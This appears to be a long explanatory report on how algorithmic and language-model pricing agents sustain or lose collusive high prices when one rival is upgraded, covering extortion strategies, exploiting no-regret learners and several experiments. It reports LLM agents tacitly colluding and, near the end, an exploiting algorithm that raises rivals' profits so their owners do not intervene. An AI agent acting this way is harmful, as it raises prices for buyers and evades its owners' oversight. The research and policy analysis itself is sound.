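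Grim trigger is not connected, because no later move can end the punishment. An upgraded agent that tests a price cut against a grim-trigger incumbent learns the incumbent's rule and destroys the arrangement at the same time. Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* calls strategies like grim trigger vengeful. It gives the stronger player a "grace period" for learning, then compares its strategy only with others that made the same early moves. By that standard, an agent that ruined the arrangement in its first week could still be playing optimally afterwards.

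Learning can also take too long to be useful. Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton that defects until its opponent happens to play a particular sequence of moves, and then cooperates while the opponent defects. If the automaton has 11 states, the opponent can take 1,024 rounds to find the sequence, which is almost three years at one price a day.

### Extortion

The stronger player can also be the one that commits. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the opponent does. These are called zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof. Some of them are extortionate. With an extortion factor of 3, the extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is always three times the opponent's gain:

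extortioner's average − 1 = 3 × (opponent's average − 1)

The extortioner needs to remember only the last round, which determines its probability of cooperating in the next one.

| Last round | Extortioner's payoff | Opponent's payoff | Extortioner's gain over 1, minus 3 × opponent's gain over 1 | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 85% |
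| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 50% |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 27% |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Each probability equals the extortioner's last move (1 for cooperation, 0 for defection) plus 1/26 of the number in the fourth column. In the long run, the extortioner's rate of cooperation settles down, so the added amounts must cancel out. The fourth column therefore averages zero over many rounds, which is the relation above.

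The opponent can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's three times as much. Its best reply is to cooperate in every round, as *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) notes for extortion strategies in general. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The opponent averages 21/11, or about 1.91, and the extortioner 41/11, or about 3.73, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

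*A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) summarises Press and Dyson's finding that, in an indefinitely repeated game, a longer memory brings no advantage against a player that considers only the last round.

The result holds only if the extortioner keeps its strategy fixed, the game lasts long enough for the averages to settle, and the opponent adapts to its own payoff without trying to change the extortioner's behavior. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) contrasts such opponents with players that have a theory of mind, which reason about what the other player is trying to do. A player of this kind might refuse by defecting in every round. Both then get 1 per round, so the player gives up 0.91 by refusing and the extortioner loses 2.73. An extortioner that can still change its strategy may then give in.

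Extortion also does poorly when successful strategies spread through a population. When two extortioners each try to gain three times as much as the other, both get only 1. According to *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012), extortionate strategies evolve into less coercive ones. Extortioners that could recognise each other would have an advantage, but only until their opponents evolved a way to defeat the recognition. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) finds that generous strategies, which forgive defections, take over in all but the smallest populations.

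Four kettle sellers are a very small population, so the effects described in these findings may not protect them for long enough to matter. But if owners copy whichever agent earns most, extortioners will soon meet each other. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that extortion is more likely to succeed when the two players come from separate populations. Buying agents that negotiate with selling agents would fit that description better than rival sellers do.

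### Playing against a learning algorithm

Extortion relies on the opponent learning how its behavior affects its long-run payoff. Many learning algorithms use a simpler method and calculate which of their own actions would have done best against what the other players did.

Regret measures how much a player lost by not choosing the best single action every time. Suppose a seller earned 20 over 100 days, and one fixed price would have earned it 23 against the prices its rivals actually charged. Its regret is 3, or 0.03 per day. An algorithm is a no-regret learner if, whatever the other players do,

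total payoff over T rounds ≥ total payoff of the best fixed action − r(T)

where r(T)/T approaches zero as T grows. The comparison holds the rivals' prices fixed, so it ignores how they would have reacted to a different price.

A no-regret learner is protected from extortion in the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earns a player 2 more than cooperating if the other player cooperates and 1 more if the other defects, so each time the learner cooperates, its regret grows by at least 1. It must therefore defect in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Against an extortioner, both players end up earning about 1 per round. The learner earns 0.91 less per round than an opponent that gave in, and the extortioner gains nothing from its strategy.

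Other games allow more exploitation. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that, under mild assumptions, a player facing a no-regret learner can secure at least its Stackelberg payoff, which is what it would get if it could announce a strategy first and the learner then played the best reply. If the learner has only two actions, the player can get no more than that.

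With more than two actions, the more sophisticated player can get more if the learner is mean-based, meaning that the learner mostly plays whatever would have done best against the average of all past play. Such a learner responds slowly to change, so the player can behave one way until the learner has adapted, then switch and profit while the average catches up.

Deng and colleagues also identify a defence, which is to use a no-swap-regret learner. This has a stronger guarantee than an ordinary no-regret learner because, in hindsight, it could not have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another, such as charging 1.70 each time it charged 1.80. No opponent can get more than the Stackelberg payoff against it. How much an upgraded rival can exploit an incumbent therefore depends partly on the incumbent's learning rule, even among rules with low regret.

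### High prices without punishment

The learner can also benefit when the other player adapts to it. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers whose product costs nothing to make. Buyers pay up to 1, and they all buy from the cheaper seller. Competition would push the price close to zero.

One seller, the learner, deploys a no-regret algorithm. The other, the optimiser, then chooses a strategy that earns it a good profit against that algorithm. The optimiser can draw its price each day from a fixed distribution. Because these prices don't depend on what the learner charges, the optimiser cannot use them to punish the learner.

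Suppose the optimiser picks its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, so it settles at 0.50. The learner then earns 0.25 on average, twice the optimiser's 0.125. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, so even this crude strategy keeps the price well above the competitive level.

The optimiser can do better by drawing its price at random between 0.37 and 1, with a 0.37/p chance that the price exceeds any p in that range. This leaves a 37% chance that it charges the maximum of 1. The learner now expects to earn about 0.37 at any price in the range, so a deep cut gains it nothing. A slight adjustment to the distribution makes the learner's best price just under 1. The optimiser makes the sale on the 63% of days when it draws a lower price, and the learner makes it on the rest. Each earns about 0.37 on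 average, and buyers pay about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues report the same figure, 2/e, from numerical work, although the constants they prove are smaller.

Both sellers provably earn a substantial share of monopoly revenue whenever the optimiser does at least as well as it would by pricing at random. If the learner has no swap regret, the sellers can be in an equilibrium where neither would gain by switching to any other algorithm. This would not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' definition, because no punishment keeps the price high.

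Two mean-based no-regret learners, or two learners with no swap regret, would drive the price in this market down to the competitive level. Replacing one of them with an optimiser could therefore create a tacit arrangement where none existed. The remaining learner would profit from its rival's upgrade, and buyers would pay higher prices.

The model is much simpler than most markets. It has only two sellers, buyers stay in the market however high the price, and each seller sees the full distribution from which the other draws its price. The results also hold in a version where the more expensive seller keeps some customers, if buyers are sensitive enough to price.

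### Adaptation, commitment and recognition

Whether the upgraded player gains depends largely on who adapts to whom. If an incumbent runs the four-state automaton above and its partner always defects, both earn 1. If the partner's owner then replaces it with an agent that can find the best reply, the new agent earns 1.50 and the incumbent earns 4, so the incumbent gets six sevenths of the combined gain. If the upgraded agent is instead an extortioner and the incumbent adapts, most of the gain goes to the upgraded agent.

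A commitment has this effect only if incumbents expect it to last. An owner that updates its agent every month will find it hard to extort anyone, because incumbents can expect the next version to behave differently and may prefer to wait. A pricing rule that hasn't changed in years is more credible, so a seller may weaken its position by replacing such a rule with a flexible model, even one that sets better prices.

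The players also have to recognise what they are facing. The four-state automaton earns 4 only after its opponent has discovered that cooperating raises its own payoff. An opponent that mistakes the automaton for a random player and keeps defecting leaves it with 1. Better recognition can therefore make an agent easier to blackmail, unless it is also willing to refuse terms that it would gain from accepting. In the automaton example, refusing would reduce the upgraded agent's payoff by 0.50 per round and the incumbent's by 3. Refusing for a while may get the upgraded agent better terms if the incumbent's owner can see this and change the automaton, but if the owner never looks, the upgraded agent loses the 0.50 per round and gains nothing in return.

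## What happens when a trained pricing algorithm meets a new rival?

Researchers have studied how agents move from an old arrangement to a new one by splitting up pairs of pricing algorithms that had settled at high prices and pairing each algorithm with one it had not trained with. Calvano and colleagues did this with their Q-learners, which kept learning after the switch but stopped trying random prices. The average profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. With only 15 available prices, the index would have been close to 0.12 even if both algorithms had charged the lowest one above the competitive price, so an index of 0.20 means that very little of the arrangement survived.

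Profits then recovered to somewhat below their old level, and they returned to that level when the researchers switched random exploration back on. At first the algorithms kept using prices that had worked against their old partners, but they adjusted and settled again in less than a tenth of the time their original training had taken. The arrangement therefore re-formed, but it took tens of thousands of periods, which is slow for a real shop. For a seller that reprices every 15 minutes, 40,000 periods is almost 14 months, and for a kettle shop that reprices once a day it is about 110 years.

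Calvano and colleagues contrast pricing with the board game Go. The program AlphaGo trained by playing against itself and could apply almost everything it learned to games against human champions. Pricing requires coordination, and different pairs learn to coordinate in different ways, so practice with one partner may help little with another.

### With learning switched off

A firm might not let its algorithm keep learning in a live market, where every experiment costs money. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) therefore trained pairs of Q-learners, froze their strategies and then rematched them. The training runs differed only in their random numbers. With their original partners, the algorithms reached an average profit index between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on costs. With new partners, they earned about the competitive profit on average, even when they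 played longer. When the researchers let the algorithms update their strategies again, fairly high profits returned, but only after many more periods.

In another test, the new rival also had different costs from the one the algorithm had trained with. The researchers adjusted product quality so that the available profits stayed the same and only the prices needed to change. The profit index was 72% lower than in training, and the lower-cost seller earned most of the remaining profit.

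Profits did carry over to new rivals under one design, in which each algorithm could see only its own last price. Its strategy was too simple to fit one particular partner, so it earned almost the same profit after rematching as it had in training. In markets with higher costs, that profit was well above the competitive level. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that firms could make collusion robust by coordinating on how they design their algorithms, even if each firm trains its own separately. Upgrading one algorithm to a different design would end that coordination. It could also leave the incumbents open to undercutting, because an algorithm that sees only its own price cannot respond to a rival's price cut while its strategy stays fixed.

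### A property of the pair

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the frozen test on a larger scale. They trained 1,024 pairs for two million periods each, then randomly matched algorithms from different pairs 2,000 times. The price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. In the two-seller market, that is a drop in the average price from about 1.78 to 1.53, close to the competitive price of 1.47. The drop was just as large when both algorithms had settled at the same price with their old partners, so having the same price beforehand was not enough to keep prices high.

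This happens because, as random exploration fades during training, a pair of algorithms visits only a few of the 225 possible combinations of last period's prices. The entries for the rest of the combinations in their tables reflect starting values or a handful of early trials. Even so, in 914 of the 1,024 pairs, the two strategies led back to the same price, or the same short cycle of prices, from every starting point. When an algorithm meets a new rival, the two soon reach combinations that neither has learned to handle with the other, and nothing leads them back to their earlier prices. This is why Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the arrangement a joint convention.

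Their average covers all 225 starting points, whereas a real upgrade would start from the price the sellers already charge. If the newcomer's strategy also keeps that price whenever both sellers charged it last period, both will keep charging it. The arrangement would then look intact until a sale or pricing error disturbed it.

The trained algorithms also tend to undercut a cooperative newcomer. The researchers matched their frozen algorithms with simple scripted sellers, including one that always charged the monopoly price. The algorithms' price index against this seller was only 0.22. Against a seller that started at a high price and played grim trigger, 77% of them undercut within four periods and set off the permanent punishment. An upgraded agent trying to keep prices high would therefore have trouble doing so with most of these incumbents, at least until they learned again.

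### Have the algorithms learned to punish?

A more capable rival should learn to keep its price high if the trained algorithm punishes undercutting. But if the high price survives only because neither of the original algorithms has found a better plan, the new rival may find one.

Calvano and colleagues give several reasons to think the punishment is real. When an algorithm was forced to cut its price, its discounted profits fell by 3 to 4% on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Algorithms with no memory, which cannot punish anyone, earned only slightly more than the price grid alone would explain. Across training settings, harsher responses to a price cut were correlated with higher profits, with a coefficient of 0.76.

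Calvano and colleagues also point to what happens after a small price cut. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and the researchers force one of them down to 1.74 for one period. In the next period its rival drops to about 1.54, and the first seller follows to about 1.55. They argue that prices would have no reason to fall further if the system were just drifting back to its resting point, but would fall further if the rival were punishing the cut. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reaffirm in a later working paper, *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, that algorithms that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

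The argument from small cuts is weaker if the algorithms also move away from the resting price when nobody has undercut. They did so in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's test. After a forced price increase, the rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51. This does not rule out punishment, because repeated-game theory allows a strategy to punish any departure from the agreed price.

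The return to the old price is also weak evidence of a learned punishment rule. Pairs with random numbers in their tables returned exactly to their earlier price in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs. Trained pairs returned faster, in about 5 periods rather than 14, and usually to a higher price. The researchers wrote two punishment rules into the tables by hand and both worked, so the algorithms could have stored such a rule but did not learn one.

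For upgrades, the most important disagreement is over how much a better player could gain. Calvano and colleagues write that their trained algorithms can hardly be exploited, however smart the opponent. About half of their pairs were in equilibrium at the prices they actually charged, and the average loss from playing less than optimally was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso instead computed the best complete plan against each frozen partner, accounting for all of the partner's later responses. That plan raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 algorithms were already playing optimally.

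They suggest that the two results differ because Calvano and colleagues looked for gains from changing a single step. They confirmed that a single cut was unprofitable in 92% of their own pairs, but a longer plan can steer the partner into a weak part of its strategy. Suppose an incumbent's strategy is to charge 1.85 whenever it charged 1.85 and its rival charged 1.62 in the previous period. Once a newcomer brings about those prices, it can keep charging 1.62 indefinitely. By the demand formula, it then earns 0.38 per period, compared with 0.32 when both charge 1.78. The incumbent earns 0.21, slightly less than the competitive profit of 0.22.

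Longer training might remove some of these weaknesses. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until their strategies stopped changing, as Calvano and colleagues do, the gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%, though five pairs is a small sample. All the experiments used the same discount factor, so they do not explain why prices fall when the algorithms become less patient. That fall in prices is some of the better evidence for punishment. On present evidence, these algorithms deter the simplest price cut, but many would not deter a rival that could plan several steps ahead.

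### Choosing an algorithm for a market full of strangers

The algorithms discussed so far were not prepared to meet an unfamiliar rival. A firm that expects to face one can choose a suitable strategy and decide how quickly it should adapt. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) asked in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* whether firms that make these choices sensibly would still end up with high prices.

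The researchers trained 1,000 Q-learning strategies and selected three groups of them. The first colluded little. The second colluded with their training partners but were easy to exploit. The third, which the researchers call robustly collusive, also did well against an opponent that played the best response to them. Each firm chooses a group and a learning rate, then plays a strategy drawn at random from that group against a strategy it did not train with. A match lasts 10,000 rounds, or about three months if sellers reprice every 15 minutes. The researchers then looked for Nash equilibria in the firms' choices of group and learning rate.

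When both sellers had the same unit cost of 1, high prices could be a rational choice. In one equilibrium, both firms chose strategies from the easily exploited group but set them to learn quickly, which limited the damage, and the profit index reached about 0.7. In another, the firms chose at random among several options and the index was about 0.5. Collusion was weaker when matches lasted only 3,000 rounds, or when the algorithms started with low estimates of what they could earn. An incumbent that starts with low estimates of what it can earn against a newcomer may therefore make competition more likely.

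Unequal costs changed the firms' choices. When one seller's unit cost was 0.8 and the other's was 1, the low-cost seller did best with strategies that colluded little, mostly with slow learning. The high-cost seller mostly chose robustly collusive strategies to protect itself. Luo and colleagues conclude that collusion no longer persists in this case. However, the profit tables in the paper's full version show that both sellers still earned slightly more than under competition, with most of the gain going to the low-cost seller. It earned about 0.36 rather than 0.31, while the high-cost seller earned about 0.19 rather than 0.17.

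Calvano and colleagues found that collusion remained high even with a larger cost difference, but their algorithms trained together and used the same settings. A cost advantage is only a rough stand-in for a more capable model, but its effect suggests that an arrangement between separately trained algorithms is harder to sustain when one of them would do better in open competition.

Luo and colleagues ran a smaller version with language models, using four price levels and 50 rounds. GPT5-nano, the smaller of two OpenAI models, mostly went straight to the competitive price whatever its opponent did. GPT5-mini's behavior depended on the history of play it was given. With no history, two copies earned about 0.23 each, barely above the competitive profit of 0.22. Copies given a history of play against a robustly collusive Q-learner earned about 0.30 each, close to the monopoly profit of 0.34.

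Another version of GPT5-mini was given a record of play against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, and told to predict its opponent's play and respond to it. Two copies of this version earned 0.29 each. When one played a copy of GPT5-mini with no history, it earned 0.23. The copy with no history earned 0.25, more than its opponent but less than it would have earned by cooperating. For an owner replacing a language model, the record passed to the new agent could matter as much as the model.

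The version with the tit-for-tat record could sometimes rebuild cooperation after a long period of competition by repeatedly offering a high price. Its success depended on its opponent, and most of the other versions stayed at the competitive price once cooperation broke down.

### Keeping or changing partners

If arrangements are specific to particular pairs, frequent changes of partner should make them harder to form. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) tested this in an experiment whose main hypotheses and analysis were registered in advance. Four agents traded in pairs across 16 markets for 8,000 rounds. Some agents kept the same partner throughout, while others got a new one at random after each episode, which lasted 50 rounds on average. Each agent contained a small language model, but a Q-learning table set the prices.

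Keeping the same partner raised the profit index by an average of 0.27 over training (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35), and the effect was positive in all 20 paired comparisons. It cannot depend entirely on punishment, because it also appeared when the researchers hid rivals' prices from the part of the agent that set prices, which then could not see a cut. At the end of training, the gap was 0.52 with hidden prices and 0.15 with visible prices. The confidence interval for the visible-price gap ran from −0.13 to 0.46, so keeping a partner may mainly have made the agents that could see prices learn faster.

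One possible explanation is that two algorithms that repeatedly compete learn from the same sequence of prices. When one tries a high price and does well, the other also does well, whatever price it charged. Both then raise their estimates at the same time, without either responding to the other. Arslan and colleagues tested predictions of this explanation, and about half came out in the expected direction, so it remains a possibility.

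They also froze agents with permanent partners and matched them with agents from the same run that they had not traded with. The profit index fell by 0.18 on average, by 0.33 when prices were visible and by 0.02 when they were hidden. Part of this loss may come simply from meeting an unfamiliar agent. In a follow-up that matched plain Q-learners with agents from outside their group, those that had kept one partner lost 0.28, and those that had changed partners throughout training lost 0.18. The difference was too uncertain to show that keeping one partner makes an agent more dependent on that partner. Training with several partners from one small group apparently did not prepare agents for a partner from outside it.

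A 25% chance of a new partner after each episode, or one change every 200 rounds on average, was enough to lower plain Q-learners' profits to the level seen with constant rematching. Frequent upgrades might similarly keep prices down when incumbents learn continuously. The comparison is loose because agents with about three permanent partners also earned little more than constantly rematched ones. Facing several rivals may therefore matter more than how long each pairing lasts, and an upgrade changes a rival without adding one.

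The effect does not appear in every kind of agent. Two untrained language models from the Qwen2.5 family earned more with a permanent partner when their prompt left out the rival's price, but two models from other families did not.

### A rival built to exploit

In most of these tests, the newcomer comes from another run of the same training method, so it is unfamiliar to the incumbent but no better at planning or predicting than the algorithm it replaces. When profits fall after the new pairing, the cause is a mismatch between the two strategies, not exploitation by either algorithm. A more capable replacement would add a second problem, because it could study the incumbent for weaknesses.

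Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a 17.5% gain, which gives some idea of what such a replacement could earn, but their calculation assumes that the replacement knows the incumbent's entire table and that the incumbent never learns. A real newcomer would have to discover the table by trying prices, and would lose money on some of them. If the incumbent were still learning, its table could also change before the newcomer had finished discovering it.

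How much the newcomer could gain also depends on the incumbent. Against the robustly collusive strategies that Luo and colleagues identified, an exploiter profits most by keeping prices high, and both sellers do well. Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms, which favor prices that have done well or have rarely been tried, are easier to exploit. UCB strategies colluded more with one another than Q-learners did, but a Q-learner that started from random values was a good response to most of them. Trained Q-learners easily exploited that same random starter, so an agent that does badly against one set of incumbents can still profit from another.

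Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye, in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets* (2023), studied a rival designed to exploit its competitors. In what they call adversarial collusion, one dominant firm manipulates sellers that have weaker pricing algorithms, according to the University of Oxford's announcement of the research (2023). This resembles an upgrade more than rematching does, because one side has the better algorithm and uses it deliberately.

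If the other algorithms' owners see their profits fall sharply, they may intervene, for example by switching their algorithms off. Rocher and colleagues show that the attacker can discourage this by steering the market so that its competitors' profits rise along with its own. The sellers then settle into a lasting arrangement in which they earn equal profits above the competitive level, at buyers' expense, and the incumbents' owners have little reason to investigate.

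## Do language models of different strength still hold prices up together?

Q-learning sellers need hundreds of thousands of periods of practice to reach high prices. A large language model needs no practice in the market, because its developer has already trained it on a vast amount of text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) began this line of research by putting two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the logit pricing market for 300 periods. They prompted each agent to maximise long-run profit and gave it the last 100 periods of prices and the notes it had written to itself. The prompt did not mention coordination or include the demand formula.

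Prices settled above the competitive level under both prompts tested. A prompt that stressed long-run profit brought profits close to the monopoly level. A prompt with the reminder that undercutting a rival usually sells more units led to an average price of about 1.69. When the two sellers had different prompts, both charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the profit-focused prompt set a higher price than its rival and earned less.

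Fish and colleagues also tested whether agents were keeping prices up to avoid a price war. They rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent choose its price again. It then chose a substantially higher price.

In later tests with two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, prices instead fell towards the competitive level. Bagaria, Wai and colleagues ran these tests for the consultancy Keystone in *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, using the same kind of market and pairing each model with a copy of itself. They suggest that smarter models react faster, so competition brings high prices down sooner. But their runs lasted 3,000 periods, compared with 300 for Fish and colleagues. o3-mini took 500 to 700 periods to reach the competitive price, so its prices would still have been falling at the end of a 300-period run. There were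 also only eight runs per model, and some GPT-4o runs never converged.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, a stronger model than either of Keystone's. Its average price was 1.79, well above the competitive price of 1.47. These runs also stopped at 300 periods, so we don't know whether GPT-5.2 would have kept the price up for 3,000. For a kettle shop that reprices once a day, 300 periods is ten months and 3,000 is more than eight years, so a high price could cost buyers a lot even if it eventually collapses.

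The choice of model matters even when the prompts stay the same. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) reused the two prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1. Under the profit-focused prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. Under the other prompt, the average price was slightly below the competitive level. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) adds that outcomes depend on the model, the prompt, how sellers deploy the model, and which competitors it faces.

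### Pairs that differ in one respect

Keppo and colleagues based most of their agents on a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). They ran each pairing ten times. A run ended when the two prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods in a row, or after 1,000 periods.

| Pairing | Average price | Above the competitive price | Periods until prices converged |
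| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two patient models | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Patient model and short-sighted model | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Model that sees its rival's past prices and model that doesn't | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Patient model and Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% | Did not converge |
| Patient model and frozen Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% | Did not converge |
| 32-billion-parameter model and 14-billion-parameter model | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |

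(In the Q-learning rows, the price is the lower of the two sellers' prices in period 1,000.)

Unequal patience weakened the arrangement without ending it. In one typical run, the patient model settled on a price of about 1.65 and the short-sighted one on 1.60. By the demand formula, the patient model would earn about 0.26 per period and the short-sighted one about 0.30. Both profits are above the 0.22 each would earn under competition and below the 0.33 each would earn at 1.80, the price that two patient models reached.

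When only one model could see its rival's past prices, the other model held its price at 1.60. The better-informed model tried 1.65, got no response, and eventually settled at 1.55. At those prices it would earn about 0.28 and its rival 0.25. An upgrade that gives one seller better market data could therefore lower the common price while increasing that seller's share of the profit.

The result with Q-learning is harder to interpret. Keppo and colleagues argue that a Q-learner cannot recognize a language model's attempts to cooperate. But they had trained each Q-learner against another Q-learner, so part of the fall in price may come from the change of partner. Even Q-learners that keep learning need tens of thousands of periods to recover from such a change, and the test lasted only 1,000.

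### Why a difference in size was not enough

The 32-billion-parameter model and its 14-billion-parameter rival reached almost the same price as two equal models, but took more than twice as long to do so. Over the first 344 periods of a typical run, the larger model charged an average of 1.82 and changed its price 48 times, while the smaller one charged an average of 1.89 and made 83 changes. The smaller model gradually settled between 1.80 and 1.85, and the larger one then moved to about 1.75. Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as a leader that anchors the price and the smaller one as a follower.

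The theory of repeated games suggests a simpler reason why the arrangement survived. By the threshold formula given earlier, two sellers charging 1.80 under grim trigger need a discount factor of only about 0.26. The prompt set it at 0.95 for both models, and each could see the other's prices. Even if a seller took 25 periods to notice that its rival had undercut it, the threat of retaliation would still deter the rival. A somewhat less capable model could therefore react slowly or price clumsily without making it profitable for its rival to break the arrangement.

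The two models also come from the same family, so they may have similar dispositions. Keppo and colleagues didn't pair two of the smaller models, so we can't tell whether convergence was slow because the models differed in size or because one of them was the smaller model. The larger model gained a small advantage. At prices of 1.75 and 1.80, it would earn about 0.34 and the smaller one 0.30.

Keppo and colleagues repeated some of their tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, running each condition five times. These tests covered only differences in patience, data and instructions, because they didn't pair GPT-5-mini with a model of a different size. Two patient copies charged an average of 2.31, and the price fell to 2.00 when one was short-sighted and to 2.09 when one lacked data about its rival. They take this as support for their earlier finding that differences between sellers weaken collusion.

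Pairing a patient seller with a short-sighted one lowered the average price from 2.31 to 2.00, but the monopoly price in this market is only about 1.93, so the original price was too high even for the sellers. If both sellers charge the average price, the demand formula gives a profit index of about 0.14 at 2.31 and 0.96 at 2.00. The sellers therefore probably earned more when their patience was unequal.

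GPT-5-mini was also very sensitive to instructions. Two short-sighted copies charged about 1.05, barely above cost, although each could have earned more in that period by charging a higher price. A prompt telling patient copies to avoid collusion lowered their price from 2.31 to 1.04. If an owner rewrites the prompt while installing a new model, the new prompt could change prices more than the new model does.

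### Markets with four vendors' models

Coordination gets harder with more than two sellers, but in Keppo and colleagues' tests the markup over the competitive price fell less steeply than they report. Three patient models reached a price of 2.00, the monopoly price for three sellers. Four averaged 1.63 and five about 1.51, which Keppo and colleagues report as 11% and 3% above the competitive price. They calculate both percentages from the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47. The correct competitive prices are 1.33 for four sellers and 1.31 for five, which makes the markups about 23% and 15%.

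All the sellers in those larger markets ran the same model. Lee instead varied the mix of models in a four-seller market, using the cheapest model from each of four vendors: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Of the eleven market compositions, four used a single model, six had two sellers running one model and two running another, and one had each seller running a different model. Lee ran each composition 20 times for 200 periods and measured the last 50 periods of each run.

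When all the agents in a market used the same model, the average profit index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. Results varied widely between runs. Sixteen of the 20 Gemini markets came close to monopoly profit, while the other four stayed at their opening price of 3.00, which drove most customers away. Half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price and half ended above it.

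GPT's sellers charged an average price of 2.62, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, so their negative index does not mean that they competed hard. Their notes contained no profit calculations, only rules for staying close to the other sellers' prices, so the market followed whichever seller had moved last. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2. Luo and colleagues had found that GPT-5 nano mostly went straight to the competitive price when it could choose from only four price levels, so this behaviour depends on the set-up.

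A market with two GPT and two DeepSeek sellers had a similar index of −0.11, but its average price was 1.55. Consumer surplus in that market was 0.96. In the all-GPT market it was only 0.29, less than the 0.36 that buyers would get under a monopoly. An upgrade that lowers sellers' profits therefore doesn't necessarily help buyers.

Each entry in the next table is the profit index for two sellers running the model on the left when the other two run the model at the top. Where the models match, the entry covers all four sellers.

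| Seller's model | Other two: Gemini | Other two: Claude | Other two: DeepSeek | Other two: GPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Claude | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| GPT | 0.17 | −0.32 | −0.48 | −0.15 |

Lee concludes that the tendency to collude is a property of the model. Results from markets where every seller used the same model support this, but in mixed markets the index for Claude sellers ranged from 0.95 alongside Gemini to 0.25 alongside GPT. A model that keeps prices high with copies of itself may be much worse at doing so with other models.

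Mixing models did not reduce collusion in general. The collusion index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in one-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models were combined seemed to matter more. Gemini and Claude together reached 0.92, the highest of the eleven compositions. Gemini and DeepSeek reached 0.73, compared with an average of 0.48 for the two models on their own, while Claude and DeepSeek reached only 0.33, below their average of 0.52.

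These comparisons are suggestive at best, because none of the two-and-two effects remains statistically significant in Lee's main test after correcting for the number of comparisons. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the market with all four models, where the index was 0.02 and half of the runs ended near the competitive price.

Lee traces Gemini's effect to the start of each run. Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and cut their prices for about 30 periods, but they had started so high that they usually stopped at a higher price than the other models would have reached. Gemini and Claude then nearly stopped changing their prices, so the market price stayed about where it was.

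GPT sellers kept most of their markets from settling. Prices converged in 102 of the 120 runs without a GPT seller, but in only 11 of the 100 runs with at least one. All-Gemini markets converged in 19 of 20 runs, while markets with two GPT and two Gemini sellers converged in one of 20. The GPT sellers kept making small price adjustments, their rivals responded to these as signals, and the GPT sellers adjusted again. An upgraded agent could unsettle a market in the same way without trying to undercut anyone.

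### Who pays for the high price

In price leadership, one seller or group of sellers sets a high price and the others follow. Lee draws on a 1983 model by d'Aspremont and colleagues in which the leaders keep the price up by selling less. The followers benefit from that price without limiting their sales, so they earn more than the leaders.

Lee's mixed markets showed a similar pattern. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers 1.79. That six-cent difference gave DeepSeek sellers an extra profit equal to about a quarter of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Across the markets split two-and-two between models, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned the least of the three models that sustained high prices. In the market with all four models, the order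 was the same except that Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

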